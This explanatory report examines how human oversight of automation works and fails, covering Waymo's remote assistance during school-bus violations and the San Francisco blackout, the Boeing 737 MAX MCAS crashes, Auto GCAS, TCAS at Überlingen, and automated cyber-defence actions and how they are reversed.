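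Other explanations are possible. The three cars that passed between the Waymo and the bus may have hidden part of the view. A flashing lamp is dark for part of each cycle, so a still picture can show it unlit. The question may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not determine which the agent meant.

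Waiting might have delayed a driver behind the car by a minute or so, but driving on could have killed a child crossing to the bus. A "No" from one remote helper is therefore weak grounds for passing a vehicle that looks enough like a school bus to have prompted the question.

The case shows that the companies' assurance about bad advice is too broad, but it does not show that remote agents usually make the cars less safe. An answer that keeps a car from passing a bus leads to no citation or federal investigation. Outsiders cannot compare the helpful answers with the harmful ones because Waymo has published neither the number of requests nor a check of the answers. The NTSB's findings may also change. As of 3 March 2026, it had not determined a probable cause and was still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, including one two days after this one that involved a bus on a special-needs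 route.

### The school-bus failures that software caused

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the Austin agent's mistake. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta, Georgia, and stopped beside a school bus whose lights were flashing. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car drove round the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and continued down its other side past the extended stop arm. The agency learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely, given how many miles the fleet had driven.

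Waymo traced the problem to a rule that its cars should not hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear its path. The rule was already in place, but Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. The software then began to classify waiting cars as obstructing buses that were not about to move.

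As with Cruise's pull-over rule, a measure meant to keep traffic flowing caused a car to move when it should have stayed still. Waymo did not mention a remote agent in its explanation. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo listed 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. It finished installing the corrected software on 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Waymo reported no collisions and said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed a bus.

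The Austin school district reported five more violations in November after Waymo said it had changed the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then the district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company on 24 November whether it would comply. Waymo declined, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, which argues that a company with documented proof of repeated violations needs clear criteria for when to stop operating.

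Waymo said its updated cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Before the NTSB published its account of the Austin incident, Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither claim comes with the number of stopped buses that the cars and the human drivers encountered, which a fair comparison would need.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents in the query, numbered RQ26006, came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

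Although most of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile could have fallen sharply, because the fleet drove much farther after the fix than it had with the faulty release. That release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, or about 18 million miles in all. Nearly a year then passed before the query, and the fleet would have driven about 100 million miles in that time even if it had not grown. The later incidents do show, however, that the fix left at least one cause in place.

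The January case suggests that one of those causes was wrong answers from remote agents. The recall stopped cars from driving on to get out of a bus's way. On East Oltorf Street, the car stayed where it was and asked a remote agent, so the correction may have worked as Waymo intended. NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents followed a reply from a remote agent. If many did, another change to the driving software alone would not prevent them.

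Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a witness or a camera. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. A clean record in Austin would therefore be stronger evidence than one in a city without cameras on its buses.

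### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars could usually do this on their own, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for a reply.

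According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and began to park its cars or call them back to its depots.

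By then the stationary cars had obstructed emergency crews. At 5:46 pm, the city's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The city's emergency chief later testified that police had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four junctions, and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company, as Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports. Waymo says it knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand.

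In early January, Waymo's representative told the regulator that the number of its cars that had stalled was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released the figures. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by the blackout. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 63.

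These figures do not measure the backlog directly. Waymo says some of the cars had stopped because of heavy traffic or other people's erratic driving, not because they were waiting for an agent at a dark traffic light. It also says only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cars stopped in intersections, but this is so close to the number of cars Waymo retrieved that it may be the same count, which would include cars parked out of the way of traffic.

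The regulator also asked how long the cars had stood still. Waymo gave no durations except the two-minute threshold, which implies at least 53 hours of stationary time across the fleet. Its answer doesn't show whether the typical wait was three minutes or thirty.

### Why a small shortage of staff becomes a long wait

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. As long as the cars send fewer than that, most get a prompt reply. If a blackout raises the number to 100 a minute, the agents fall behind by 60 requests every minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

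More generally, if requests arrive at a rate *a* and the agents can answer them at a lower rate *s*, a car that asks after *t* minutes will wait *t* × (*a* ÷ *s* − 1) minutes. In the example, *a* ÷ *s* is 2.5, so each minute of blackout adds 1.5 minutes to the wait. Doubling the staff to 40 would cut the wait after ten minutes from 15 minutes to 2.5. Halving the requests to 50 a minute would have the same effect, without the company having to find 20 more trained people on a Saturday evening.

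The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 20 a minute after the first ten minutes, the agents reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another 30 minutes to clear it. During that time, some of their answers will come too late to be useful. A picture sent 15 minutes ago may show a junction that has since filled with traffic, so the agent needs a new one, and the request takes longer.

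A real queue can move more slowly than this arithmetic predicts, because stationary cars get in each other's way. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* to pictures of Waymo cars blocking one another during the blackout. If the car at the front of a lane is 600th in the queue, the car behind it can't move even if an agent answers it early. Agents would have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith has seen such queues managed poorly elsewhere in the industry and warns that this can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of agents would cause.

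Companies can normally employ few remote agents because their cars run into trouble at different times and places. A blackout removes this advantage because hundreds of cars face the same problem within minutes. An earthquake or flood would have the same effect.

### Did the agents or the network fail?

Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests, but lost connections could instead explain them, since a car without a connection cannot receive an answer even if agents are free. The power cut also disabled mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and CBS News says the cars lost contact with their base.

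Waymo reported in its filing that agents received far more requests than usual, so many of the cars must have been able to reach them. The filing does not mention a loss of connection. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company again said that the surge in requests had overwhelmed its system.

However, the published numbers do not fully support this account. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the outage, says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all the crossings took place between noon and the suspension of service, the cars averaged about 20 a minute. If about 70 agents were on duty, as in February 2026, and each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered 140 a minute. That is seven times the average rate of crossings, so the agents could have kept up even if the cars had asked for confirmation at every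 light.

For a backlog to form, some of these conditions must have been different. The crossings may have bunched together after 5 pm, each answer may have taken minutes, or most of the agents may have been busy with cars caught in traffic or in other cities. A weak connection could also have slowed every exchange without cutting it off. Smith also raises the possibility that the agents replied but the cars rejected their advice. The request log would show which of these happened, but Waymo has not published it.

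Whichever explanation is right, Waymo had five hours' warning between the first dark traffic lights and the surge. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The timeline supports him. Waymo began sending some cars back at about 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power, and it kept carrying passengers for almost another three hours.

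Companies also choose what a car does while it waits for an answer. Several told the Senate office that their cars often pull over or otherwise reach a minimal risk condition if they cannot get a timely answer. In San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars waited in the junction. Smith argues that this behaviour affects whether a car counts as fully driverless in the engineering sense. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, meaning the car deals with its own failures and needs nobody to take over. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, the category for cars that depend on a person when they reach their limits.

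### More helpers or fewer questions

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Regulators would find it hard to decide how many backup staff to require, because the number depends on how many requests a fleet sends on an ordinary day and how many it would send in an emergency, and the companies keep the first figure secret. Staffing levels give only a loose upper limit on ordinary requests. If 70 agents spent every minute answering 30-second requests from 3,000 cars, each car could ask almost three times an hour, but the true rate could be a small fraction of that.

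Extra remote agents would not help once a car needs someone to move it physically. During the fireworks on 4 July 2026, several driverless cars stalled in San Francisco's crowded streets, and some reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The mayor has since asked California to require companies to show in tests that their cars can handle large public events.

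Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote helpers. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request fewer confirmations at dark traffic lights. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests, which should let managers withdraw cars sooner than they did in December. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small and is now adapting them to the fleet's current size.

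The change is sensible because it should shorten the queue of requests to remote agents, and it will probably prevent a repeat of the same jam. But cars will also cross more junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking anyone, at the moments when pedestrians and other drivers are least predictable. Waymo cites the 7,000 successful crossings as evidence that the cars can do this safely. It has not said how many of those crossings a remote agent confirmed first, so the figure does not show how well the cars manage on their own.

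## What does aviation show about pilots as the check on automation?

Unlike Waymo's remote agents, airline pilots sit at the controls, read the instruments without a network delay and practise failures in simulators. Aircraft designers therefore count on them to correct automation that goes wrong. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crews could not do so, and 346 people died. Other automatic systems have saved pilots who could not act in time.

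### How MCAS worked

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

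MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. The pilots' control column moves only the elevator, a smaller hinged panel at the stabiliser's rear edge. A badly set stabiliser can therefore keep the nose down even when the pilots pull hard on the column.

According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS pushed the nose down again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches. MCAS followed a fixed rule written by engineers and used no machine learning.

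The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators counted this among the causes of the first crash. One faulty sensor could make MCAS keep responding to a nonexistent stall for as long as the false reading lasted.

### The Lion Air flights

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. An American repair firm had miscalibrated it, and Lion Air's maintenance staff had probably not tested it when they installed it, according to Malaysiakini.

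After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each push but only partly corrected the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

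On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. After several nose-down pushes, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

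The crew on that flight survived the fault, but this is weak evidence that crews generally would. The next crew had the same aircraft and the same false reading and did not find the same solution. AP reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction.

### What the Ethiopian Airlines crew faced

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor never showed more than 15.3. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the next five minutes from the flight recorders.

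The false reading affected several systems besides MCAS. The captain's control column began to shake, the normal warning of a stall, and his displays showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's. A caution light came on for the anti-ice system. The crew tried and failed twice to engage the autopilot. On the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds, but it lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed calculated from the faulty sensor's data.

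MCAS first activated 76 seconds after the sensor failed. In nine seconds it moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. By then the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units, and five seconds after he released the trim switch MCAS activated again. This time he trimmed for nine seconds, which cut the second activation short.

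The first officer then suggested the cutout switches despite the misleading warnings, and the captain agreed. They probably used them about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. When MCAS commanded a third push, the stabiliser did not move.

### Why disconnecting MCAS was not enough

The cutout switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, because both used the same motor. The stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units, half its setting before MCAS first activated. At the rate of the captain's last correction, about 11 more seconds of electric trim would have restored the earlier setting. With the motor disconnected, the pilots had to turn a trim wheel by hand. The first officer tried this about 70 seconds after the cutout and reported within seconds that it was not working.

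The aircraft was also speeding up. The engines had stayed near their take-off setting, and the automatic throttle was no longer receiving valid commands because the left and right speed readings disagreed. The crew received no explicit alert about this. The accurate airspeed display showed 267 knots when MCAS first activated, 332 at the cutout and about 367 two and a half minutes later, above the aircraft's limit of 340.

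Air loads on the tail grow with the square of airspeed, so a stabiliser at the same angle to the air produces almost 1.9 times as much force at 367 knots as at 267. The pilots had to pull back on the column against that load, which also made the trim wheel harder to turn.

While the motor was disconnected, the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and dropped when only one did. Any task that took the first officer's hands off the column, including turning the trim wheel, therefore made it harder for the captain to keep the aircraft level. The trim wheel also became harder to turn as the aircraft gained speed.

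The crew eventually reconnected the motor and made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft dived, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after that activation began. All 157 people on board died.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had instructed pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The crew broke that instruction by reconnecting the motor, but obeying it would have left them with a trim wheel they had already failed to turn. Reducing thrust earlier would have kept the loads down. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving on its own, includes disengaging the automatic throttle.

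Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing and drew sharp criticism from American and French investigators, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Even if the crew made mistakes, the aircraft's design had left them little margin for error.

### How Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots

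Before the MAX entered service, Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A "major" failure could reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement of the stabiliser, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the column. It also assumed that they would follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. The NTSB's account of these assumptions does not define "immediate" in seconds.

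A hazard rating determines how much protection the design must include. Boeing's confidence in the pilots' response supported a lower rating, which allowed a design that depended more on the pilots. If Boeing was wrong about how they would respond, the rating was wrong too.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have used, then assessing their response. It did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn in an aircraft that otherwise behaved normally. The control column did not shake to warn of a stall, and there were no alerts about conflicting airspeeds or altitudes.

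On the real flights, the fault that triggered MCAS also set off those other warnings. The pilots had to work out which warnings were true and which checklist to use while struggling to hold the nose up. The shaking column was especially misleading because pilots usually respond to a stall by lowering the nose, which was already too low.

Boeing used the same assumptions for its other aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA guidance, so the problem extended beyond one company's assessment of one function. As early as 2002, a joint FAA-industry study found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

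The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the agency to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a fault, and to require the same of other airliner manufacturers. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show which action is most urgent when several alerts sound together. More experience with MCAS alone would not have taught pilots which action to take first in that situation. The NTSB compared the two crashes with the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009, whose crew also received a series of failure messages that did not help them find the cause.

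### What the redesign changed

In a 2019 statement on the Lion Air investigation, Boeing described changes to MCAS. The system would activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to overcome its effect with the control column. Boeing also updated its crew manuals and pilot training.

The first change would have prevented the MCAS activations in both crashes, because the sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by up to 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. When two sensors conflict, comparing them cannot show which is right, but this isn't necessary because MCAS can stay off while the pilots fly the aircraft.

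Comparing the sensors does not help if both give the same wrong reading. The other two changes cover that case by limiting how far MCAS can move the stabiliser and leaving the pilots enough control to recover. The pilots still have to respond, but they no longer have to counteract the software repeatedly.

### When software takes over from a fighter pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into terrain because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

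In May 2016, a trainee in an F-16 passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His instructor repeatedly radioed "recover" as the jet dived from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, the trainee was less than four seconds from death when the jet rolled upright and climbed. He woke during the dive and began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already started the recovery.

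Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The jet rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The system prompts the pilot to act before it takes over, and hands back control once the aircraft is safe. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

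A jet diving at 45 degrees and 600 mph needs about 540 metres of height to level out at 5 g, ignoring the roll and any change in speed. Each second of delay uses another 190 metres. To give the pilot two more seconds to answer a warning, the system would have to intervene 380 metres higher, where pilots sometimes dive deliberately.

Waiting until the last recoverable moment therefore keeps the software from interfering with normal flying. The designers ranked non-interference above preventing collisions, and doing no harm above both. Doing no harm rules out manoeuvres beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot.

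An error by Auto GCAS would also usually be easier to survive than one by MCAS. An unnecessary climb takes the aircraft away from the ground, and the pilot can then resume the flight, whereas MCAS moved an airliner towards the ground soon after take-off. A sudden climb can still be dangerous if another jet is close by, so the system must let pilots fly in formation without interruption.

Engineers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries by Auto GCAS over 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were representative, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 560 recoveries. In service, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives an F-16 total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*.

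These totals depend on what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which uses a simpler version of the system in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without the system taking control. Deciding whether that was a save requires judging what the pilot would have done without the alert.

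The case for Auto GCAS does not depend on settling every disputed save, because an unconscious pilot cannot approve a recovery. The trainee's instructor could only shout over the radio. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system on its F-16s in 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### When a controller and a warning disagreed over Überlingen

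Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally fly these maneuvers themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo jet with two pilots were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two stations and noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the DHL crew to descend.

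The DHL crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who did not know about the automatic instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan required the DHL jet to stay level, and the TCAS plan required the Tupolev to climb. The crews had no consistent rule for choosing between the two plans. German investigators found that the international guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory.

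International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite. TCAS gets priority because it coordinates the two aircraft directly, while a controller may not know what instructions it has issued until the crews report them by radio. Pilots may still depart from the instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft.

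## What do automated cyber defences do without approval, and how have they failed?

TCAS looks for one kind of danger, an aircraft on a collision course. Security software has to detect less obvious threats, because an intruder using a stolen password looks much like an employee at work. The software can still disconnect a computer, lock an account or delete a file within seconds, without human approval. Staff can usually reverse a single mistake. Three failures between 2023 and 2025 did much wider damage, because faulty updates reached many machines before anyone stopped them.

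### From detection to response

Automated defences collect records of activity, such as logins, file changes and network connections. They compare these records with fixed rules or pass them to a machine-learning model, which often produces a score. The customer's settings determine the response to each score. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites, uses such a model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). Each website's owner decides which scores to block.

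Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company records a million logins a day, 100 of them by an intruder. A detector that catches 87 of those 100 and wrongly flags one harmless login in a thousand will raise about 1,087 alarms, only 8 percent of them real. If the software disabled an account at every alarm, it could lock out nearly a thousand innocent users a day.

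Designers can reduce these errors by requiring more evidence before a system responds. Older monitoring tools compare set streams of data with fixed thresholds, according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026). Newer systems built on AI agents can consider earlier events and fetch more records about a user or machine. But gathering this evidence takes time, and Lazer and colleagues warn that agents become harder to predict and audit as they gain autonomy.

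### How to undo each response

The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that staff are on duty and can still log in to their own tools.

| Response | How to undo it | Who can do it | How fast | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an internet address | Remove the block | Network or security administrator | Minutes | Visits and orders refused in the meantime |
| Isolate a host | Release it from the security console | Security administrator | Minutes, if the machine is online | Work that depended on the machine |
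| Disable an account | Enable it again | Account or security administrator | Minutes | Work the user could not do |
| Quarantine a file | Restore it from quarantine | Administrator, sometimes the user | Minutes | Usually nothing |
| Delete a file | Restore a backup or rebuild the file | Administrator with access to backups | Minutes to days | Changes since the last backup, or the whole file |
| Wipe a machine | Reinstall the software and restore the data | IT staff | Hours to days | Data without a backup, and traces of the intruder |
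| Install a patch | Remove it or return to the earlier version | IT staff or the software's maker | Minutes if the machine still starts, otherwise hours to days | Work during the outage |

Quarantine is about as effective as deletion at stopping a malicious program from running, and it keeps a copy in case the alarm was false. Software therefore has little reason to delete a suspicious file immediately. Wiping a machine is also rarely urgent, because isolating it stops the attack from spreading while someone decides whether to wipe it.

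Patches are harder to judge because delaying one leaves a known flaw open to attackers, but a bad patch can stop the machine from starting, and then nobody can send it a correction over the network.

### How Microsoft's automatic containment works

Microsoft's Defender security software has a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, the software combines signals from devices, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls, and automatically contains or disables them.

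Defender contains a suspect device by making other devices block communication with it, as a Microsoft employee explains in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*. This works even if the suspect device does not run Defender, which helps against intruders who deliberately choose unprotected machines.

Isolation instead takes effect on the suspect device. If the device is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. A laptop shut on Friday evening could therefore lose its connection on Monday morning, more than two days after the original alarm.

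An administrator can reverse a containment by selecting it from a list of past actions and choosing "Undo", according to Microsoft's instructions. Microsoft advises customers to finish investigating the incident before releasing devices and accounts. The command is quick, but the investigation may take hours, and a wrongly contained server stays cut off until someone is confident enough to release it.

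The same trackr.live article quotes Microsoft's claim that Defender maintains at least 99 percent confidence for containment actions. If this means that 99 in 100 containments stop a real attack, a customer with 200 containments a year would see about two mistakes. This threshold is far stricter than the 2 percent in the earlier host isolation example. A strict threshold makes sense if analysts still review the weaker alarms, because any real attacks among them would otherwise go unanswered. The 99 percent figure comes from Microsoft, not from an outside test.

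### A design that acts alone only on reversible steps

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research system from Indiana University that restricts what the software may do alone. If one computer makes more than 25 logins within ten seconds, the system examines the pattern of logins around it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program earns rewards for correct results, chooses which records to check and gives a verdict. A language model then writes an explanation for the analyst.

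The design separates reversible responses, such as quarantining an inbox, from irreversible ones, such as wiping data. A second language model, the critic, must find the evidence sufficient before a reversible response goes ahead. An irreversible response also needs a person's approval. The system must write a script to undo each action it proposes.

The paper is inconsistent about which actions need approval. One passage allows reversible containment to run automatically, while another requires a person to approve any change to the infrastructure. The paper also lists disconnecting a host as irreversible, although an administrator can usually reconnect one in minutes. It counts ending a user's live session as reversible, even though this may destroy unsaved work. The safety of a rule that lets software take only reversible steps depends on classifying those steps correctly, and the paper's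 list needs more care.

The researchers tested the system on recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included attacks staged by a friendly team. In eight days of data not used to train the policy, 91 percent of the system's alarms were correct and the system detected 87 percent of the attacks. The paper claims the best combined score among comparable detectors, but its table lists 0.92 for an earlier detector and 0.89 for the new system.

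These tests did not cover containment, because the trained policy can look up records and give a verdict but cannot isolate a machine. The results therefore show how well it recognises an attack, but not whether its undo scripts work. According to the paper's summary, the whole cycle, including human approval, takes a median of 6.3 seconds, but the detailed timings add up to that figure without any time for a person to read the recommendation and respond. The system's makers produced all of these results.

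### How an attacker can provoke a lockout

An attacker who knows what triggers a defence can trigger it deliberately. Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the usernames can lock out the staff without breaking in. If a company has 2,000 employees and locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords, an attacker can keep everyone out with 10,000 attempts every half hour, which is fewer than six a second.

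Blocking an internet address can also cut off users who pose no threat. The people in an office often share one address, so a single infected laptop can get all of them blocked. For some kinds of traffic, an attacker can forge the sender's address, so the defence may block a supplier or customer who sent nothing.

An intruder inside a company's network could easily set off a trigger like Sentinel-RL's by making 26 quick logins. If the defence isolated machines automatically, an intruder on a server that hundreds of employees use could get that server disconnected. The same threshold would miss an intruder who made two logins a second, or 172,800 a day.

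In Sentinel-RL, the trigger only starts an investigation, and the policy must find evidence in at least two separate sources before it gives a verdict. The design also includes a simulated copy of the network that checks each proposed action for side effects, such as isolating the only server that looks up internet addresses. Both measures should make it harder for an attacker to provoke a lockout, but Vallabhaneni and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker trying to do so.

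Administrators can also exclude chosen users from Microsoft's automatic containment, which can keep an emergency account working when the software has disabled others. But an intruder who takes over an excluded account escapes the automatic response, so the list should be short and staff should watch those accounts closely.

### How much autonomy is in use?

According to *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* (Bali, 2026), only 14 percent of security professionals in Darktrace's 2026 survey said they let AI act without human approval, and 74 percent were limiting its autonomy until it could explain its decisions better. Darktrace sells security software that acts on its own and promotes it as easy to understand, so it benefits if buyers see poor explanations as the main obstacle. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what organisations in general do.

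The 14 percent figure is also a poor guide to automation that does not use AI. Spam filters hold back messages and antivirus programs remove files under rules many customers would not call AI. A security manager could truthfully say that no AI acts without approval even if a fixed rule deletes files on every company computer. A rule of this kind failed in January 2023.

### The Defender rule that deleted shortcuts

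Office documents can contain small programs called macros, which attackers use to run malicious code. Microsoft Defender has an optional rule that stops macros from calling Windows functions directly. On 13 January 2023, an update made the rule match ordinary Windows shortcuts, and Defender deleted these small files, which open programs from the desktop or Start menu.

The programs were still installed, but many people could no longer find or open them. According to a Microsoft notice republished by AppRiver (2023), the problem began at 08:51 UTC and a corrected update was out by 18:03. The update prevented further deletions but did not restore the missing shortcuts.

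Microsoft instead gave administrators a script to recreate the deleted shortcuts. It worked for a significant share of the affected applications, but administrators had to add any others themselves (Woodgate, 2023, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*). By 23 January, ten days after the deletions, Microsoft had reached version 5.0 of the script, which could also recover files from snapshots Windows had saved.

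Administrators reported that the shortcuts had not gone into Defender's local quarantine, where a simple "restore" command might have recovered them, according to the blog post *Latest Defender Update KB2267602 Bug Deletes Shortcuts*, which collected their findings. ITPro's *Windows Defender update deletes Start Menu, Taskbar, Desktop shortcuts* reports that some users found theirs in the recycle bin of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service.

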